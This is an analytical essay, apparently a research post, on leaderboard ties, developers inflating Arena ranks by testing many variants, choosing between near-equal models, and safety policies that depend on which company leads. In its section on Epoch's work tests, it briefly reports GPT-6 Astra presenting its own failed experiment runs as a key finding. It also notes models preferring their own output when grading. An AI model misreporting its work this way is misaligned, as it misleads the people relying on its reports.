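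Arena defends its independence mainly by pointing to its openness. It publishes its ranking software, a log of changes to the method and a fraction of its votes so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard. Once it starts testing a public model, it won't pause or stop the test, so a developer can't call off a test that is going badly. Arena has also argued that it has a commercial reason to stay neutral, because AI companies want reliable evaluations (Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*).

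These are real safeguards, but outsiders can't audit the votes that Arena holds back or learn how many private variants a laboratory tested before a launch. Sacra, an investment research firm, sees a "structural conflict of perception" even if the scoring is sound. Private testing creates a more specific conflict. Laboratories use it to pick the best of dozens of internal candidates (Zhang, 2025, *LMArena*), and Arena has little commercial reason to limit something its customers value.

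### Why a prize for first place rewards extra attempts

Many critics argue that leaderboards push developers towards the wrong kind of work. Their argument assumes that first place earns much more than second, that noise often decides the order of close rivals, and that extra attempts take fewer resources than real improvements. If all three hold, a developer near the top should spend more of its effort on extra attempts and on whatever wins votes.

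Noise alone can raise a model's rank when a developer enters more than one copy of it. Hays and colleagues simulated Arena's leaderboards as of 1 January 2026, treating the published scores as the models' true scores. When a developer entered one extra copy of a model, the better copy sometimes ranked seven or more places higher than the model did when entered alone.

They also proved that entering an extra copy of a model helps its developer under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that a developer cares only about ranking first, either overall or in a narrower class such as open-weight or cheap models. Another copy gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. It also changes which opponents everyone faces, but with enough votes this matters less than the extra chance. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each ranks first 10% of the time. If one of them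 enters ten copies instead, it ranks first 10 times out of 19, or 53%.

Testing extra versions also adds little expense. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that developers usually already have several candidate versions when they finish training, and that Arena's users vote for free. If two equal rivals each test ten versions, neither gains an advantage, but the winner's score is inflated by 9.3 points, compared with 2.8 if each tests only one. Their twenty versions also use up votes that could have made other models' scores more precise.

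Inflating a model's score by 7.7 points raises its expected share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 51.1%. If customers responded only to the size of that difference, hardly anyone would bother to test ten variants in the hope of a lucky score. The testing becomes worthwhile when those 7.7 points decide which model ranks first.

Fresh votes after release remove the gain from private testing, but not the gain from publicly releasing several near-copies. To remove that gain, Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before the votes come in. A model's score could not exceed the score of any model its developer had ranked above it. If a developer released two identical copies, the second-ranked copy could never score higher than the first, so releasing it would add nothing. A developer might still rank its models dishonestly. For instance, it might place an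 open-weight model above a closed model it believes is better, so that a bad score for the closed model couldn't limit the open-weight model's score in its own class.

### What first place is worth

The weakest premise is that first place brings a much larger reward than second, because there seems to be no causal study of how first place affects a model's use or downloads. *The Leaderboard Illusion* and other critiques mostly assume the reward exists. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that rank correlates with commercial adoption, but that correlation would exist even if nobody read leaderboards, since better models tend to get both more votes and more customers.

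*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It matches Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the tokens. But a model 150 points behind would win only 30% of votes against the leader, so the band is very wide. The result shows that customers mostly use good models, but it doesn't distinguish first place from second or even tenth.

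Traffic on OpenRouter has also become less concentrated. The effective number of developers sharing it, which gives more weight to larger developers, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If first place won most of the customers, traffic would probably have become more concentrated. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models.

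Maverick's second place doesn't seem to have helped Meta much. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, found that Meta's share of tokens on hosting platforms fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. But this is a poor test of the value of a high rank, because the rank lasted only days and ended in a scandal.

The evidence that Arena rankings affect funding consists of general statements. TechCrunch (2026) says Arena influences funding, product launches and publicity, and Hays and colleagues write that investors treat its rankings as credible. Neither estimates how much first place adds to a company's funding or share price. Traders have bet more than $200 million on who will rank first, but that money goes to other traders.

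Near-ties would make a good natural experiment. Which of two nearly tied models comes first is almost random, so a later difference in their use would probably come from the rank itself. Raman and colleagues had 620 days of OpenRouter traffic, and Arena publishes its past leaderboards. Someone could compare models that barely took first place with models that barely missed it, although there may be too few cases for a precise answer.

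The incentive argument can hold without a measurement of the reward for a high rank, because developers act on what they expect to gain. Meta put an Arena score in its launch announcement and tested at least 27 variants beforehand, so it evidently valued a high rank. But without that measurement, nobody can tell how much effort developers divert from other work to compete for first place.

### Does the competition also improve the models?

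Defenders of leaderboards can reply that companies competing for first place also build better models. LMArena similarly argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits users too. This is right when the variants differ in quality. In the example with a 10-point spread, most of the gain from picking the best of ten variants reflected a real difference in quality.

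Raman and colleagues' findings fit this reply. A developer's new model tended to improve most in the categories where the developer had been furthest behind, such as coding or creative writing. Each extra 10 points behind the best rival went with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be noise, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers checked for that and concluded that it couldn't explain the whole pattern. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between Arena's first and tenth models shrank by 53%.

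They don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this. Developers also have customers who complain about bad code, and would presumably fix it without a ranking. All these improvements are also in Arena scores, which can rise because a model has become more useful or because its developer has learned what voters like. The experimental Maverick had a very high Arena score, but testers were disappointed with the model elsewhere.

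Despite the competition, the models still have different strengths. Relative to their overall scores, Google's and Meta's models were stronger in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed a different pattern.

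## Choosing a model to buy when the leaders are tied

A company that needs a model has to choose one, but it doesn't have to believe that its choice is the best. If two models cost the same and otherwise suit the buyer equally well, the buyer should take the one with the higher score, even if no test can separate them. It is more likely to be the better model, and a mistake will do little harm.

### How much a wrong choice costs

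A buyer who chooses the worse of two models loses only the true difference between them. If that difference is δ and the standard error of the measured difference is s, the worse model gets the higher score with probability Φ(−δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring model therefore loses δ × Φ(−δ/s) on average.

For the top two models on Arena in early September 2026, s was about 3.3 points, assuming independent errors:

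| True gap (Arena points) | Chance of choosing the worse model | Average loss (Arena points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Choosing the worse model becomes less likely as the true gap grows, and when the gap is tiny, a mistake loses little. The average loss therefore peaks at a moderate gap and never exceeds 0.17 × s. Here that is just over half an Arena point, or less than a tenth of a percentage point in expected votes. The maximum is higher with more than two candidates, and the chosen model is likely to perform slightly below its advertised score because of the winner's curse.

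### Two points for twice the price

Buyers lose money when they pay extra for the top rank in a tie. In the Arena table that IT之家 published on 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, at its "high" setting, was second with 1505 points and cost half as much.

Suppose a typical request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and every model uses the same number.

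| Model | Score | Cost of 1,000 answers | Fable 5's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | $45.00 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ±4 | $22.50 | 50.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ±10 | $4.63 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ±9 | $3.38 | 51.9% |

In 1,000 comparisons with Opus, users would prefer Fable 5's answer about 503 times and Opus's 497. The buyer would pay $22.50 more for a net gain of six preferred answers, or nearly $4 each. Even that gain is doubtful, because the interval for the two-point lead runs from −4 to +8 points.

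The argument for choosing Opus over Fable 5 also applies to choosing Muse Spark over Opus, since those two are statistically tied and Muse Spark costs about a fifth as much. Muse Spark is also tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is cheaper still. But Gemini's score, which was still preliminary, is 13 points below Fable 5's, with an interval of about ±10, so a buyer who always moves to the cheaper of two tied models ends up with one that is measurably worse than the first. A 92% saving may well be worth 13 points, but the buyer should decide directly how large a gap the lower price would justify.

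### When the dearer model is worth its price

Whether to buy the more expensive model depends on how much a failure costs. If the model costs c more per task and each failure costs the buyer L, it is worth buying when its success rate is higher by more than c/L.

In tests by the analyst firm Signal65, Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer weighted errors than Claude Opus 5 but cost $2.46 per correct task, nearly twice as much as Opus (Shrout, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*). Suppose the more expensive model costs $1.20 more per task. If an employee paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to fix a failure, the cost of a failure, L, is $30 and the break-even gap is 4 percentage points. If a failure costs $300, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. A law firm and a company that sorts customer emails could therefore reasonably choose different models based on the same scores.

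Fable 5's two-point lead on Arena may also understate its advantage on hard work, because most models can answer everyday questions well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Human evaluators judged Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8, a later model with the same token price as Opus 4.6. With 240 projects, that is 38 successes against 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Paying twice the token price looks reasonable for nearly twice the accepted work, although a buyer would still have to reject most of what Fable 5 produces.

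The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives similar advice about the next version. Mowshowitz expects no noticeable improvement over the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. For subscribers who stay within their quota, Fable 5.2 costs nothing extra, so its higher price is no reason to avoid it.

Token prices can also mislead in the other direction, because some models use far more tokens than others. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but, by the company's measurements, generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Each task took 45 minutes on average and cost $26.54. A buyer who compared only prices per million tokens would miss most of the difference in cost. The model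 is also too slow for customers waiting for a reply, even if its answers are slightly better.

### The tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Two of the leading models in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so buyers couldn't choose between them on price. They also roughly tied on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

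Epoch AI then tested both models and four others on work from its own office. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

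Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

The percentages measure the share of items on a grading list that a model satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items it satisfied may be the easy ones. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employer would have to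 reject that report even if it satisfied most of the items on the list.

In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% on Epoch's work tasks, while Astra was 3 points ahead on the capabilities index. In November, the newer versions tied on the index, but the newer Fable was 17 points ahead on the work tasks. The index was a poor guide to the gap on these tasks both times.

Seventeen points is a large gap, but a small test can produce large gaps by chance. With 11 tasks, a 17-point lead would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks were below about 25 points. With a single attempt per task, one bad run could move a model's average by several points. Hand grading also depends on the graders' judgement, and the tasks reflect the needs of one research organisation. The result is good enough for Epoch itself to choose Fable 5.2, since both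 models have the same price per token and the evidence favours Fable 5.2. It is much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

### Why a general tie can hide a clear winner

A general index works much like a weighted average, so a lead on one kind of task can cancel a deficit on another. If model X leads model Y by 6 points in mathematics and trails it by 6 in software engineering, an index that weights the two subjects equally will show a tie. For a buyer whose work is 10% mathematics and 90% software engineering, X trails by 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 points.

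Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra first topped the capabilities index, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record. A software company that bought the overall leader would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

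Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra changed places from one ranking to the next in November. The two Arena results below come from IT之家. The last row comes from GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used it to test new models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

| Ranking | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
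| Epoch's capabilities index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work | 82% | 65% |
| Arena, web development | 1824 ±16 (1st) | 1766 ±15 (5th) |
| Arena, agents | 27.4% (1st) | 13.9% (7th) |
| GDPx | Behind Astra | 1st |

GDPx and Epoch's test both aim to measure real work, yet they favour different models. One could be wrong, or each could be right about its own tasks. Astra leads Kan and colleagues' benchmark, but they call it bad at software engineering, which fits its lower position on Arena's web development table.

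On Arena's text leaderboard, where people mostly ask everyday questions, Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503 points. Google's Carbon was first, 24 points higher, and cost a quarter as much per token. Someone buying a general chat assistant would have had little reason to consider Fable 5.2.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, also depends on the task. In web development, Fable led by 5 points with an interval of about ±19, so it would be hard to justify the higher price from those votes. On the agents table, Arena scores models by a percentage it calls net improvement. Fable had 27.4%, with an interval of ±3.0, and Opus had 19.1%, so a company that mainly runs agents might reasonably pay double.

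### A test on the buyer's own tasks

Buyers can learn more from a small test of their own than from a more precise score on a general index. The test doesn't have to be large enough to prove which model is better. If the two models disagree on 20% of tasks, the buyer with a break-even gap of 4 points would need about 970 tasks, by Kotawala's formula, to have an 80% chance of finding a true 4-point gap statistically significant. Few companies would grade that many by hand.

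But this buyer only needs to choose a model. It can buy the more expensive one if that model scores more than 4 points higher in the test, and the cheaper one otherwise. With 150 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points, so the average loss from choosing wrongly is at most 0.17 × 3.7, or about 0.6 points. At $30 per failure, that is 19 cents a task. A buyer with a million tasks a year should run a bigger test, because the loss could add up to $190,000, but one with a thousand tasks probably shouldn't bother.

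A company that uses one of the candidate models to grade the answers could get a biased result. Hong found that the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work. It helps to compare the models on each task separately. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. For that task, a cheaper model that also made acceptable charts would have been just as good, even if it scored lower on other tasks.

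### How US agencies treat near-equal bids

Government buyers were choosing between near-equal offers long before AI leaderboards existed. When sealed bids were equal in every respect, the US Federal Acquisition Regulation long gave priority to small businesses, then required a drawing by lot to break any remaining tie. Most large purchases are harder because the bids differ in both quality and price. In a "best value" competition, officials rate each proposal and decide whether a better one is worth its higher price. Losing bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews whether the agency followed its own rules.

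If officials find no meaningful difference in quality, they can choose by price. In a December 2025 award that GAO describes, the contracting officer concluded that all the bidders posed substantially equal performance risk. The contract went to the cheapest, STI, at $31.4 million. AVMAC, which had bid $35.7 million, protested.

Agencies can also pass over a proposal that they consider better. In another case decided by the GAO, one bidder's management plan was rated "Very Good" and the other's "Acceptable". The agency recognised that the first bidder was technically superior but chose the second, at $138.9 million instead of $157.5 million. The losing bidder protested in this case too. Both agencies declined to pay roughly 13% more, the earlier one because it saw no real difference between the proposals and this one because it decided the difference wasn't worth the money.

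GAO lets an agency treat proposals as equal even if they aren't identical. In a dispute between Booz Allen Hamilton and the General Services Administration, it reasoned that proposals are "essentially equal" when there is no meaningful overall difference in what the bidders offer, according to the trade publication PubKGroup. This judgement is closer to an equivalence margin than to a statistical tie.

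The agency needs more than matching ratings to support that judgement. In another case, an agency argued that it didn't need to explain why it considered two staffing plans equal because it had rated both "acceptable". According to PubKGroup, GAO rejected this argument because the agency had promised to compare how much better one service was than another. Two options with the same rating on a coarse scale can still differ in useful ways, as can systems in the same WMT cluster.

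An agency doesn't have to choose the cheaper of two bidders with identical ratings. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* describes a decision in which GAO let an agency consider more than price in that situation. In a different case, GAO accepted a 91% premium for a higher-rated proposal. But SmallGovCon adds that an agency that pays more must give a rational explanation of why the better offer is worth it, even when the tender says that price matters less than quality.

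An AI buyer could apply this last rule informally. If Fable 5 completed twice as many of the buyer's projects as Opus 4.6, that would be a good explanation for paying twice as much for it, whereas first place on the leaderboard would be a poor one.

### Buying from several suppliers

A buyer may not have to choose a single model. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Because the ceilings were equal, the Pentagon didn't have to decide which company was best, though it could still give them very different amounts of work.

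Buying from several suppliers is most useful when models tie overall but have different strengths. In the invented example, X is 6 points better at mathematics and Y is 6 points better at software. A buyer with equal amounts of both kinds of work gets the same average result from either model. Sending each task to the stronger model raises that average by 3 points. Buyers can also route tasks by price, and O'Shei recommends using expensive models only for tasks that cheaper, faster ones can't handle.

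Keeping two suppliers also gives the buyer an alternative if one raises its prices, withdraws a model or has an outage. But each supplier needs its own contract, security review and software connections, and the buyer has to decide which model gets each task. A small company with one kind of task would probably gain less from a second supplier than it spent on adding one. When models X and Y are equally good at everything, routing tasks between them doesn't improve the results.

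A buyer who makes several awards still has to decide where to stop. An article in the National Law Review describes an agency that stopped at what it called a "clear break" in proposal quality. GAO objected that price seemed to have played no part in setting that break. The agency should have asked whether the higher-rated proposals were worth their extra cost. Anyone who buys only from a leaderboard's top tier makes the same mistake, because a model just outside it may be slightly worse and far cheaper.

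### Do buyers use leaderboard ranks?

There is little good evidence on how much ranks affect purchases. Xu and colleagues write that leaderboards influence procurement and spending on deployment, but they give this as a reason to study rankings and don't measure the effect. The OpenRouter traffic that Raman and colleagues analysed can't show whether customers looked at a ranking, ran their own tests or followed a colleague's advice.

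Public tenders would be better evidence, because they often state in advance how the buyer will score each bid. Tenders that give points for a place on Arena or a similar leaderboard are hard to find. Ranks may still have influence, since an official could use a leaderboard to decide which companies to invite and never mention it in the tender. The Pentagon may have chosen its four well-known laboratories this way, or it may have based the choice on security, existing relationships or the companies' size.

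Surveys of corporate buyers call for caution, particularly when the publisher sells models or has invested in a company that does. The usual questions are also too vague to show why a buyer chose a model. A manager who answers "performance" may mean the model's leaderboard rank, its results in a trial on the company's own documents, or that the staff liked it. A more useful survey would ask which scores the buyer looked at, how far apart they were, and how much more the chosen model cost.

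## Safety rules that depend on who leads

A buyer who can't tell which of two models is better can pick either and lose little. A tie matters more when an AI company's safety rules depend on who is ahead, as some do, because it can decide whether anyone has to slow down. The clearest example is Appendix A of the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

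### The three scenarios in Appendix A

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
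| Competitors are safe | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could adopt one at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

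None of the three covers a close rival with weak safeguards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless competitor will have one next month, the appendix doesn't require a delay. It also doesn't require one when Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. The company expects to lack this information in many cases and says it will use its best judgement.

A tie removes Anthropic's duty to delay, but the company may still have to explain its decision to go ahead. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

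### What counts as highly capable

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The new rate must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

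This definition doesn't refer to rank, so several companies could have highly capable models at once. It is also hard to apply, because the second route describes a company's pace of progress over several models and it isn't obvious which of them counts as highly capable.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the filing didn't name the future models or say when they would arrive.

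The evidence from the summer was just as close. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

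These people had Anthropic's own data. To apply the first scenario, Anthropic would also have to judge how soon its rivals will cross the same threshold, without seeing their data.

### What a tie does

Suppose companies A and B both adopt the first scenario as their rule, and both develop a highly capable model in the same month. A can't have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, because B already has one, and the same is true for B. Each can truthfully say that it doesn't lead, so the rule binds neither, even if neither can show that its model is safe. If A had developed the same model alone, it would have had to delay.

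This can happen even if the companies aren't equal, since A could be four months ahead and still lack clear evidence of it. A third company that nobody has been watching closely could also be enough to release them both, because the condition covers every competitor.

In the second scenario, the rule helps keep the rivals safe only if they already are. If A has strong evidence that B's risks are contained, A must match B's safeguards, and the same applies to B. But if neither has adequate safeguards, neither has to act first, so the rule can't make them improve.

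Close races like the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are normal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The appendix doesn't define "soon", but if a few months counts as soon, Anthropic would seldom be able to show that it leads. The gap could widen once AI speeds up research, since the first company to benefit might pull away.

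Even a clear lead might end before the safety work does. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If it took three years and Anthropic led by six months, the duty to delay would end with about two and a half years of work left. Lifland concludes that the US and China probably need to agree on a slowdown.

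### Who bears the uncertainty

Anthropic's rule requires stronger evidence to start the duty than to end it. The duty starts only with "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it ends when Anthropic "no longer" believes that it has a significant lead. Mixed evidence may therefore be too weak to start the duty but enough to end it.

A rule could reverse the burden of proof by requiring a company to delay unless it can show that it isn't ahead. The table compares the two versions and a rule that follows the best estimate. It assumes that a company can estimate its lead with a standard error of two months, and that proof means a 95% confidence interval entirely on one side of zero.

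| True lead | Must delay if it proves a lead | Must delay if the estimate shows a lead | Must delay unless it proves it isn't ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | 85% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 months ahead | 32% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Level | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 3 months behind | Under 0.1% | 7% | 68% |
| 6 months behind | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 15% |

If the duty applies only when there is proof that a company leads, a company that is really three months ahead escapes it about two times in three, which puts the people its model might harm at risk. If the duty applies unless there is proof that a company does not lead, a company three months behind still has to delay about two times in three. The delay hurts that company, and it hurts everyone else too if a more careless rival gains ground.

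If two companies are exactly level and use the same data, the first version almost always lets both continue, while the last almost always makes both wait, so neither gains on the other. Following the estimate would make exactly one of them wait, chosen effectively at random, which seems the least attractive result in a tie.

A company that must delay only if its lead is proven has little reason to measure that lead precisely and good reason to describe its rivals as close behind. Companies test extra versions of a model to rank first on leaderboards, but under this rule they would benefit from appearing tied. If a company instead had to prove that it was not ahead to avoid a delay, it would have a reason to collect evidence about its rivals, though much of that evidence would remain secret.

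### Anthropic's case for considering competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. This commitment didn't depend on who was ahead, although a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

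Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

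RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with invented numbers. Suppose AI goes well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if someone else does. Stopping permanently would then be a mistake, but a limited delay might be worthwhile. If the delay raised the chance of success under Anthropic from 80% to 90%, but a rival overtook Anthropic with probability q, the overall chance would be 90% − 30% × q, which is above 80% when q is below one-third. A company with a large lead should therefore delay, but a company in a tie might not want to.

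This is a good reason for a single company to consider its lead, but a much weaker one for all of them to use the same rule, because each may believe that it is the careful one. If two tied companies delayed together, neither would be more likely to overtake the other, and both could use the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its headline. Each company fears slowing down alone, even if all would prefer to slow down together.

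The usual answer is an agreement that the companies can check. Anthropic has said that for a pause, the leading laboratories would need to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this didn't look like a genuine call to slow down. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

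Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for wanting to lead. A leading company can do more to move others towards better safety practices, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei concedes that a company that is behind still has some of this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on this concession and argues that a company can set an example from second or joint first place, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If Mowshowitz is right about setting an example, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep most of its influence.

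### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Separately, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

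Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files needed to copy the model. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. In explaining the delay, he didn't mention Appendix A or claim a lead that would trigger it, but the timing suggests a link, since Anthropic had declared the research threshold met only weeks earlier.

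The same passage describes the other US companies as only a few months behind or ahead, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic also announced a minimum length for the delay and a month for restarting, whereas the appendix would have required it to wait until it had a strong safety argument or lost its lead.

The delay fits another part of the policy much better. Appendix A says even when none of the three scenarios applies, Anthropic may take cautionary action and "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic (2026) made this freedom explicit in April, after readers found the previous wording unclear. The public evidence therefore suggests the delay was voluntary, though Anthropic could have considered the appendix internally without saying so.

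Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. In Lifland's model, delaying the next model by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues and the company can still make most of the same discoveries. Lifland thinks this somewhat underestimates the effect on safety.

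Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. A company can pause voluntarily without proving that it leads, but others then have no way to test whether it has kept its word.

### Other companies' clauses about rivals

Three other developers' 2025 frameworks also had conditions that depended on competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

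This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its safeguards. If OpenAI can't tell what safeguards a competitor has, it keeps its own in place, whereas under Anthropic's first scenario, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't tell. A tie in capability makes no difference by itself. But once OpenAI has proof, it only has to beat the weakest rival's protections, which could be very low.

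Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it didn't specify how much evidence of this Google would need. Two companies with this clause could each wait for the other to adopt the protocols first.

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" causes a problem when models tie, because neither of two equally dangerous models is the only one that enables the scenario. The first developer to reach that level might have to stop, while the second could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the first model already exists.

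### The EU rule that covers every tied model

The EU's AI Act also compares models with the leaders, but a developer can't avoid its extra duties by showing that a rival is just as good. Those duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would both qualify if they were equally capable. If one were slightly better, the other might still be close enough to match it.

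Imprecise comparisons therefore have opposite effects under the two rules. They make it harder for Anthropic to prove that it leads, so fewer companies have to delay. They also make it harder to show that a model falls short of the leaders, so a regulator who treated statistical ties as matches would cover more models. The Act doesn't specify how close a model must be to count as a match.

In practice, the European Commission rarely needs to settle that question, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold as technology improves. Its July 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before a large training run begins. The Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the threshold, so a model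 can come under the rule before anyone has scored it.

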